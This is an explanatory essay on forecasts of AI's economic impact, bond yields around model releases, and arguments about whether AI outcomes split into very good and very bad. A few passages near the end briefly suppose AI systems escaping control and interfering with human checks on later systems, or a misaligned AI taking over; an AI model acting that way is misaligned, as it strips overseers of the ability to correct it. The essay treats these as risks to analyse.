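- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

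On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2050, first overall and then in the rapid scenario. "AI experts" combines company employees and policy researchers. Growth is the yearly average for 2045–2049.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth: overall / rapid | Labour force participation: overall / rapid | Wealth held by richest tenth: overall / rapid |
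|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58% / 55% | 75% / 80% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60% / 54% | 75% / 80% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58% / 55% | 74.5% / 75% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60% / 58% | 75% / 80% |

US growth has recently averaged 2.4% a year, about 62% of adults are in the labour force, and the richest tenth of households hold about 71% of wealth. The economists' forecasts have precedents even in the rapid scenario. Growth averaged about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973, participation was last at the forecast level before women entered the workforce in large numbers, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939.

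Only part of the expected fall in labour force participation comes from AI. Economists expect participation to drop to about 59% by 2050 even if AI progresses slowly, largely because the population is ageing. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect it to fall about four percentage points further, or roughly 11 million people at today's population. Unemployment rises only to 6% in that scenario, because the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

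Economists also expect the median household to earn more in the rapid scenario, about $100,000 in 2050 compared with $93,000 otherwise. But they expect workers' share of national income to fall from 55% to 45%, so most of the extra income would go to people who own capital.

Few forecasters expect AI to change how satisfied people are with their lives. Americans rated their lives at an average of 6.7 out of 10 in 2024, and economists forecast 6.5 for 2050 in the rapid scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, most median forecasts of life satisfaction in 2040 fall within a narrow band at every pace of AI progress. But respondents pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the Covid-19 pandemic moved this measure much. It may be too insensitive to show how much a technology changes the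 world.

### What one extra point of growth amounts to

An economy that grows by 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, and one that grows by 3.5% doubles in 20. Karger and colleagues calculate that US output in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion on the economists' overall forecast. The first figure is 25% higher, a difference about as large as the US economy's growth since 2016. After fifty years of growth at 3.5% rather than 2.5%, output would be about 63% higher.

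These are large sums, but far from explosive growth. Growth of 3.5% a year for 25 years makes an economy 2.4 times as large, whereas growth of 30% a year makes it about 700 times as large. No group's median forecast comes close to 30%, even assuming that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030.

The overall growth forecast of 2.5% is less conservative than it looks, because an ageing population should slow growth and the two other long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues found are 1.3% and 1.6%. But the economists expect 2.0% even in the slow scenario, so only about half a percentage point of their forecast seems to depend on faster AI progress. They expect total factor productivity to grow by 1.5% a year by 2050, up from about 1% now, an increase similar to that of the late-1990s information technology boom. In the rapid scenario they expect it to grow by 2.5% a year, an increase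 more than twice as large as the boom's.

The economy is about 40% larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In the bottleneck model from the section on growth, AI could produce that gain by making only 29% of tasks free, even if the people who used to do them produced nothing afterwards. Economists who expect AI to surpass people at most tasks must therefore think that businesses will be slow to use it, or that something else will limit output.

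Their written explanations support this. The reason they gave most often was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly, citing electrification, cars and personal computers as examples. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, climate change and falling immigration. Some thought rapid progress itself could reduce growth by causing social unrest or leading many people to stop working. Karger and colleagues had also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

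The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all of this. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure after such breakthroughs, since it is unclear whether it would count output in space.

These reasons are plausible for 2030 but less persuasive for 2050, when businesses would have had twenty years to adopt systems that were already better than people at most tasks. AI experts seem to give the delays less weight, since a quarter of them forecast growth of 10% or more by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

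### Tails and peaks

Central forecasts leave out outcomes that people consider unlikely but possible. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth by 2050 would be below 1% a year and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. Karger and colleagues also fitted a curve to each economist's answers and pooled the curves. The pooled curve gives a 10% chance of growth above 8.43%. That figure is higher than 7% because pooling includes the views of economists who expect much faster growth than the median economist does.

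In the rapid scenario for 2050, the economists' pooled forecast gives about a 14% chance that labour force participation will be below 45%. At today's population, that would mean at least 46 million fewer people in the labour force. Economists give the rapid scenario itself only a 14% chance, so it adds about two percentage points to the overall probability of such an outcome. A quarter of superforecasters gave a central forecast of 36% participation or lower in the rapid scenario.

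These forecasts don't show two peaks, but the method could hardly have revealed them. Each respondent gave only a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. Karger and colleagues then fitted a normal curve for growth and a beta curve for participation, neither of which can have two peaks inside its range.

Suppose an economist thinks growth is equally likely to be near 1% or near 7%, with a standard deviation of half a point around each. The economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile answers would be about 0.6%, 4% and 7.4%. A normal curve fitted to those answers peaks at 4% and gives a 29% chance of growth between 3% and 5%, which the economist considers almost impossible. The published charts also group everything below 45% participation at their edge, so they cannot show whether that 14% is a thin tail or a second peak.

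The scenarios provide a better test of one version of the second claim. If AI's capabilities determined which of two very different economies emerged, forecasts for the rapid scenario should lie far from the rest. Economists' median forecasts for growth in 2030 are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. The standard deviation is about 1.4 points for the slow and moderate scenarios combined and 2.0 points for the rapid one. Two normal curves with these widths and centres about a point apart combine into a single peak, whatever weight each has.

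Economists therefore do not treat rapid progress as a switch of this kind, at least for growth. But their answers don't rule out that they see two possible results within the rapid scenario.

### What the experts disagree about

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts into four parts.

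| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about what happens within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what happens within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

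Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about how AI of a given capability would affect the economy.

A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If one economist at 6.7% and another at 20% agree that the scenario would add one point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. But when Karger and colleagues asked everyone to assume the rapid scenario, the middle half of central growth forecasts for 2030 ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

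The result depends on economists expecting the rapid scenario to add little growth. Karger and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 8% and 6% in the rapid scenario and 2% to 2.4% otherwise. Differences between the scenarios then account for 89% of the variation in their forecasts. People who expect explosive growth from capable AI could easily disagree mainly about when it will arrive.

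The scenarios also describe AI's abilities only as of 2030. Two economists who both assume the rapid scenario may imagine very different AI in 2050, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. The finding is therefore more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the similar problem that respondents may have pictured different abilities under the same label, but think it had little effect because the written explanations were broadly consistent.

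A later survey fits their conclusion for the near term. In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey, but the median forecast for overall growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys. For 2050, the LEAP median was half a point higher, at 3.0%.

### AI researchers on automated research

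Economists know more than most people about how technologies spread, but AI researchers may be better able to judge whether AI will soon improve itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and current and former staff of leading AI companies.

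Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research projects under human direction, and eventually runs whole research cycles itself. One professor expected that people would then become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them. Predictions diverged beyond that point. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive progress more seriously than academics did, and the interviewees disagreed about when it might happen. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

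Many also expected companies to keep their best research systems private. Selling access would help competitors and use up scarce computing power, although companies may still want to sell it because they need to show investors revenue. If companies hold these systems back, economists and superforecasters will base their forecasts on weaker systems than the ones that matter most. That is a good reason to listen to insiders, even though they have a financial interest in AI being important.

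The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. People who dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion had little reason to take part. Some of the counts are also uncertain. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies increasingly to reserve such systems for internal use, but in the detailed results it was half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Field and colleagues used the AI model Claude to classify some of the answers, including these.

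### How reliable the forecasts are

Selection affects the larger surveys too. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the especially well-known group. The sample was also younger and more European than the experts invited. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference, but they could not adjust for people's interest in AI.

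The way researchers ask a question can matter even more. Different wordings of the same definition can shift forecast dates by 10 to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound almost identical. Karger and colleagues suspect that the historical data displayed prominently in their own survey drew forecasts towards past trends.

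One of LEAP's early questions was about how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the chances of different scenarios. The two can differ. If someone is sure that a quarter of the panel will call progress rapid and the rest will call it moderate, their correct answer for "rapid" is 25%, but the chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" is zero. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both its report and the post, and the writer titotal later published a full explanation of the error.

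Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of AGI have yet resolved, so nobody can tell whose probabilities are well calibrated. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions with deadlines much nearer than 2050.

The forecasts that have resolved tend to underestimate what AI can do. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader's comment below the article notes that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together solved three of them. The miss is therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, but the institute had already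 found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was a task that takes a person 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

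Economists could underestimate AI's capabilities without underestimating its impact. If they are right about growth under the rapid scenario, being certain of that scenario would raise their growth forecast for 2050 by only one percentage point. The little evidence on AI's actual use also fits their forecasts better. Economists expected AI to assist with about 10% of US working hours in 2030. If the measured share keeps rising at its average pace since late 2024, it will be between 8% and 12% at the start of 2030, depending on whether the average includes the dip in August 2026.

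## What interest rates and asset prices show

Investors risk money if they are wrong about AI, which is more than the little reputation forecasters risk. If investors expected AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity, they would presumably trade on it, and prices would move. The most informative price may be the long-term real interest rate, even though it has no obvious link to AI. This rate is what lenders earn, after inflation, on loans of ten years or more.

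### Why either extreme should raise rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting either a golden age or human extinction should raise this rate long before the event itself. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save, because extra money will matter less to them then, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. If fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, the interest rate rises until the two match.

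In the simplest version of the argument, the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*.

Here *ρ* is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to spending a year from now), *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *γ* is how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to people once their income has doubled. The table sets *γ* to 1 and *ρ* to 1%, as Chow and colleagues do.

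| Outlook | Impatience | Extinction risk | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with a 10% yearly risk of extinction | 1% | 10% | 1% | 12% |

The argument that expected growth raises interest rates has exceptions. If people care only about how their income compares with their neighbours', a boom that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less. New goods could have the same effect, since a treatment that added twenty healthy years to life would keep extra money valuable even to people who were already rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a similar objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing. In both cases, extinction risk would still raise rates.

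### When good and bad prospects cancel out

Hardship that people expect to survive has the opposite effect to extinction. Someone who fears losing a job to AI has a strong reason to save, and more saving lowers interest rates. If growth is uncertain and follows a bell-shaped curve with variance *v*, the formula gains a term for precautionary saving:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*v*.

In ordinary times, when growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the new term lowers the interest rate by only 0.02 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it would lower the rate by 2 points, so average growth of 3% would give the same 2% interest rate as steady growth of 1%.

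Interest rates can therefore stay the same even when people expect either prosperity or hardship. Suppose people think their income in ten years is equally likely to be three times today's or 32% below it. An extra dollar would be worth a third as much to them as it is today in the good case and about one and a half times as much in the bad case, or roughly 0.9 times as much on average. It would also be worth about 0.9 times as much after ten years of certain growth at 1%, so the ten-year interest rate would be 2% under either outlook. The rate would still be 2% if the two equally likely outcomes were unlimited wealth and a 45% fall in income. Ordinary-looking rates are thus no evidence against the claim that AI will bring either a golden age or widespread hardship.

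Long-term interest rates are also weak evidence against a modest chance of the extremes. The 10% risk in the table is yearly, which would leave only a 4% chance of surviving thirty years. Suppose instead that there is a 10% total chance that, within thirty years, everyone will be dead or so rich that money hardly matters. A bond that makes a single payment in thirty years would then lose about 10% of its value, which would raise its yield (the yearly return to a buyer) from 2% to only 2.4%. A 50% chance would raise the yield to 4.4%, and a 90% chance to about 10%. Long-term rates near 2% are therefore strong evidence that investors are not nearly certain of such an outcome. They are little evidence against a chance like the 11% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give to a level-10 impact by 2040.

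### Whether rates follow growth expectations

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using professional forecasters' ten-year predictions for up to 89 countries. They measured real rates with inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and elsewhere by subtracting expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They also adjusted for the risk that a government would default.

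Countries and years with higher expected growth had higher real rates. When expected growth rose or fell by one percentage point, real rates moved the same way by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. If that average held for explosive growth, a rise in expected growth from 1% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points, half as much as in the table but still easy to see. But no forecast in the data was close to 30%, so this calculation goes far beyond the evidence. Changes in expected growth also explained at most 10% of the variation in how rates changed, so other influences, such as ageing populations, could easily hide a small effect from AI.

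The evidence on extinction is more indirect. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results suggest that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But the people in these studies faced their own deaths rather than everyone's, and many had children to provide for.

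### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked directly for AI's effect on US government bonds. The 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

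Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In a narrower window of 15 trading days on each side, random dates produced changes as extreme as those around the real dates about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. In the wider window they did so 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

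The pattern is clearer among releases that were good news for AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, and the probability of a fall that large arising by chance was 0.7% for the narrow window and 4% for the wide one.

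The result holds up fairly well. Dropping any one release makes little difference, so the result isn't driven by GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping certain sets of two or three releases makes the effect statistically insignificant but doesn't change its direction. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, and the estimate relies on the assumption that the effects of neighbouring releases simply add together.

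Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, measured changes in the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. They used three-day windows, which let in less unrelated news than longer ones. Across 26 AI releases, each of four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Because the releases are almost the same as those in the earlier study, this result checks the method but doesn't independently confirm the finding. The estimates also fell by nearly as much around Federal Reserve meetings, which suggests that a drop of this size is not unique to AI news.

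### Why good news might lower yields

These results are the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. If faster AI progress made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Taken literally, a simple version of the formula, with *γ* equal to 2, implies that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by about 1.5 points, or the yearly chance by about 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that a series of increasingly capable models led investors to lower either estimate by that much.

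Investors may instead expect AI to make some people rich and others poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return from holding shares rather than safe loans rises from 6% to over 20%. This can happen if the gains go mainly to shareholders, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds fear for their wages. If Maresca is right, low rates are compatible with very fast growth, so bond yields are a poor test of whether investors expect it.

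Ricardo Caballero, another economist, has a more optimistic explanation. Wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so an AI boom that enriches them increases savings and pushes interest rates down, even if most people also gain.

AI could also make government debt safer, because faster growth brings in more tax. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron calculate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Yields would fall by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced this in. Andrews and Farboodi found that the cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear change around AI releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

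According to Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. That would fit Maresca's account if investors expect freely available models to spread the gains more widely, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

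The event studies are therefore good evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but it is hard to infer from them what investors expect, because the same fall in yields could reflect expectations of slower growth, less danger, more inequality or healthier public finances.

### Why real rates are higher than in 2020

Despite these falls, real rates have risen this decade. Christensen and Rudebusch's figures imply that the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US bonds rose about one and a half percentage points, from close to zero in January 2020 to a little below 2% in September 2025. That is far below the 12% or 31% in the table.

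AI probably didn't cause most of this rise. Chow and colleagues put the same yield at 1.6% at the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, so nearly all of the increase came before investors had much reason to think about generative AI. Christensen and Rudebusch found that news about government borrowing, the other popular explanation, accounted for only about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate, and they call the rest a puzzle. Haver Analytics points to a similar pattern in Europe and Australia, which makes any purely American cause less convincing.

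Borrowing costs rose again in 2026. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan linked the rise partly to an oil shock and partly to AI, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. Building data centres on that scale requires borrowing, which can raise rates whether or not the investment pays off. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, argues from the experience of the 1990s that real rates are still lower than a lasting productivity boom would imply. Federal Reserve officials disagree about the direction of AI's effect on rates. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, while Chair Kevin Warsh expects it to hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

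### What share prices can reveal

The shares of AI companies are harder to interpret, although they look like a more direct measure. A share is a claim on future profits, so its price depends on how large those profits will be, whether the company's owners will keep them, and how much investors value money in the future.

Faster growth can even lower share prices. If a company's profits grow with the economy forever, its shares are worth roughly next year's profit divided by *r* − *g*, the interest rate minus the growth rate. With an impatience of 1% and *γ* equal to 2, a rise in growth from 1% to 3% raises the interest rate from 3% to 7%. *r* − *g* then doubles from 2% to 4%, so the share price halves relative to next year's profit. With *γ* equal to 1, *r* − *g* doesn't change. Economists disagree about the right value of *γ*, so a rise in the stock market doesn't necessarily mean that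 investors expect faster growth.

High prices for AI companies suggest that investors expect them to earn a lot, but a company's earnings don't measure its benefit to society. Cars transformed the twentieth century, yet most early carmakers failed, and competition could likewise pass most of AI's benefits to customers. A company could also profit by selling systems that replace workers, in which case its shares would rise as wages fell. Some people may also push up the price of AI shares by buying them as insurance against losing their own income to AI, an idea that the economist Andrew Chen has explored.

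Share prices are no better at measuring the risk of extinction. Extinction would make every share worthless, but if investors thought a company had a 10% chance of causing it and a 90% chance of tripling its profits, the company's shares could still rise steeply. Neither the S&P 500 index of large US companies nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI companies use, moved consistently in either direction around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

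### How far to trust the market

Few investors trade on what will happen in twenty or thirty years. A fund manager who sold long-term bonds today because of AI might lose money for a decade before being proved right, and clients would probably leave before then. But the manager could profit before transformative AI arrives, once other investors come to expect it. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years rose from 2% to 5%, its price would fall by 58%, and anyone who had bet against it would gain immediately.

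A bet on extinction works the same way if fear spreads before the disaster. If the disaster comes without warning, the only way to gain from predicting it is to borrow money and spend it beforehand, and banks limit how much people can borrow against future income. Market prices therefore probably reflect extinction risk less fully than they reflect growth.

Investors may also be wrong. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI is unlikely within that period or markets are badly underestimating it. Low rates are consistent with either explanation. In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates. A likely reason is that people who expect explosive growth own a small share of the world's savings. Bond prices mostly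 reflect the views of pension funds, banks and governments, which have no special knowledge of AI.

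## Why outcomes might split into very good and very bad

Forecasts and market prices cannot settle whether AI's outcomes divide into very good and very bad ones. There is also a general argument that they will, based on what a very powerful technology makes possible. People rarely set it out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A more powerful technology makes much better and much worse futures possible.
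2. Some of these futures are irreversible.
3. Success or failure at controlling advanced AI feeds on itself, so small early differences grow.
4. Middling futures are therefore unstable, and the world ends up either very well or very badly.

### Power, permanence and feedback

More powerful AI makes both better and worse outcomes possible, since a system that can design new medicines can probably design new poisons too. This widens the range of outcomes but doesn't necessarily split them into very good and very bad, because a wide distribution can still have a single peak.

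Some outcomes could well be irreversible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two routes to "lock-in", a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. An AI system that enforces a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and check its goals against the originals, so the constitution could last indefinitely. Groups that settle other star systems could also keep them permanently if the distances between stars make the systems easy to defend. Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Both routes depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check this judgement against data.

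Permanence alone doesn't split outcomes into very good and very bad, because a mediocre outcome could become permanent too. Suppose the state of the world is a score from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). It starts at 50 and rises or falls by 10 points each decade with equal probability. If only 0 and 100 are permanent, the world eventually reaches one of them. But if there is also a 10% chance each decade that the current score becomes permanent, the world has only a 19% chance of reaching 0 or 100. The most likely final score is 50.

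Feedback is a better reason to expect a split. Suppose the score's distance from 50 doubles every decade until the score reaches 0 or 100. If every starting score between 40 and 60 is equally likely, the world has an 84% chance of reaching one of the extremes within fifty years. The split takes time to develop, so if something stopped the feedback after twenty years, the possible scores would be spread evenly between 10 and 90.

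Success or failure in controlling AI could plausibly reinforce itself. Systems that people control could help them check the next generation, while systems that had escaped control could interfere with those checks. But failures also prompt people to correct them, as OpenAI's pause in September 2026 showed. Nobody knows whether the reinforcing or the correcting effect would be stronger with much more capable systems.

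Even complete success at controlling AI doesn't guarantee a very good future. Forethought points out that a permanent global dictator could create a society almost anywhere between the worst possible and the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. To argue that outcomes split into very good and very bad, one also needs a reason to think that a future without disaster would be close to the best possible. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether there is such a reason.

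### Bostrom's version and the Dichotomy thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best-known source of the view that AI's outcomes are likely to be either very good or very bad. He introduced the idea of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It would be an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI took over and created a future of almost no value, even if it kept some humans alive as people keep giant pandas.

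Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't distinguish acceptable futures from superb ones, which makes sense if acceptable futures tend to become superb anyway. Bostrom suggested, fairly cautiously, that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. In a passage that Forethought quotes, he said that thinking in terms of existential risk helps most when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and helps less if they vary continuously.

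Forethought makes this idea precise in a thesis called Dichotomy, which has two parts. The first is that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly two-peaked distribution, with one cluster of outcomes near zero, another at a high value and little probability between them. The second is that no action can move an outcome outside these clusters. Someone could believe that the future will probably be either terrible or wonderful and still reject Dichotomy because they think people might be able to bring about something in between if they tried.

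To see why Dichotomy matters for Maxipok, compare an action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person takes the action, and *K* the expected value of the future if there is no catastrophe. *P*₀ and *K*₀ are the same quantities for the baseline, and a catastrophe has a value of zero. The action's overall impact is then

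(*P* − *P*₀) · *K*₀ + *P* · (*K* − *K*₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. Forethought defines Maxipok more precisely as the claim that, in the most important decisions, any action that is close to the best overall is also close to the best on existential impact alone.

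Forethought gives an example in which following Maxipok would do harm. Terrorists have biological weapons that create a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its permanent authoritarianism and loss of cultural diversity would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a future without the government is worth 100, the calculation is:

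- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5
- overall impact: −4

Maxipok still implies choosing the world government, because it counts only the 1% extinction risk that the government would remove. On these numbers, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

This example could not arise if Dichotomy were true. To lower the expected value of the future by 5%, the government would have to create about a 5% chance of ending up in the near-zero cluster. That would be an existential risk, so Maxipok would also imply rejecting the government. The case for Maxipok therefore depends heavily on whether there is a good reason to believe Dichotomy. Forethought considers three possible reasons.

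### Whether societies converge on the good

One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. If civilisations that achieve 1% of the possible value almost always go on to achieve 90%, few will stay between those levels.

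Great wealth might lead people to give away a larger share of their money. Most people get less and less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but helping twice as many others may seem about twice as good. Suppose someone gets ln(*x*) of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on themselves and *y*/1,000,000 from giving away *y* dollars. A person with $100,000 gives nothing away, because each dollar gives them more satisfaction if they spend it on themselves. A person with $1 billion spends $1 million on themselves and gives away the other 99.9%. A very rich civilisation could therefore spend most of its resources on helping others, even if its people cared about them only weakly.

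The model assumes that only altruistic desires keep growing with wealth, but other desires may too. Some people may want to live as long as possible or own as many galaxies as they can. Many could each want to be the richest person alive, and that competition has no natural end. People who do want to do good may be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, keep building temples to their god. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) also notes that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is not encouraging, although billionaires are still poor compared with the people in these scenarios.

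Current agreement about values is also a weak reason to expect convergence. People with very different values all want health and wealth, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they have to decide what to use them for. A hedonist might favour a life of uninterrupted bliss that someone who values achievement would consider almost empty.

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people avoid learning them, or learn them and don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to arrive at the same ones. Convergence is still possible, but Dichotomy is true only if it is nearly certain for every civilisation above some threshold.

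### Whether value has a ceiling

Another defence is that the best possible future may not be much better than one that already seems excellent. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all happy and free, without war or environmental destruction. Few people would give up that future for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. That suggests there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that common-sense utopia is close to it.

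The mathematical version adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a function, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), that rises steeply at first and levels off towards a maximum. If common-sense utopia has a total well-being of 2, its value is tanh(2), or 96% of the maximum. A civilisation ten times as large could add no more than four percentage points. Most futures in which people survive and do well would then be in the high cluster.

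For this to support Dichotomy, the ceiling must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but high enough that the world hasn't already done so. It must also apply only to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, and there are many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such a small change, so doubling the well-being humanity adds would be about twice as good, as if there were no ceiling.

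Very bad futures are a more serious problem, because suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. Making a civilisation full of suffering ten times as large would seem to make it about ten times as bad. The values of bad futures would then range enormously far below zero instead of clustering near it. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so if a utopia around one star is close to the best possible future, the worst could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so anyone who accepted this reasoning would have to reject Maxipok.

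### Whether the best uses of resources dwarf the rest

Dichotomy could also be true if a few uses of resources are vastly better than all others. Forethought calls whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is whatever computer produces the most pleasure per joule of energy. A civilisation that makes valorium would have an enormously good future, and any other would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Forethought tests a version in which the likely uses of resources, excluding the best and the harmful ones, produce on average less than a thousandth as much value as the best.

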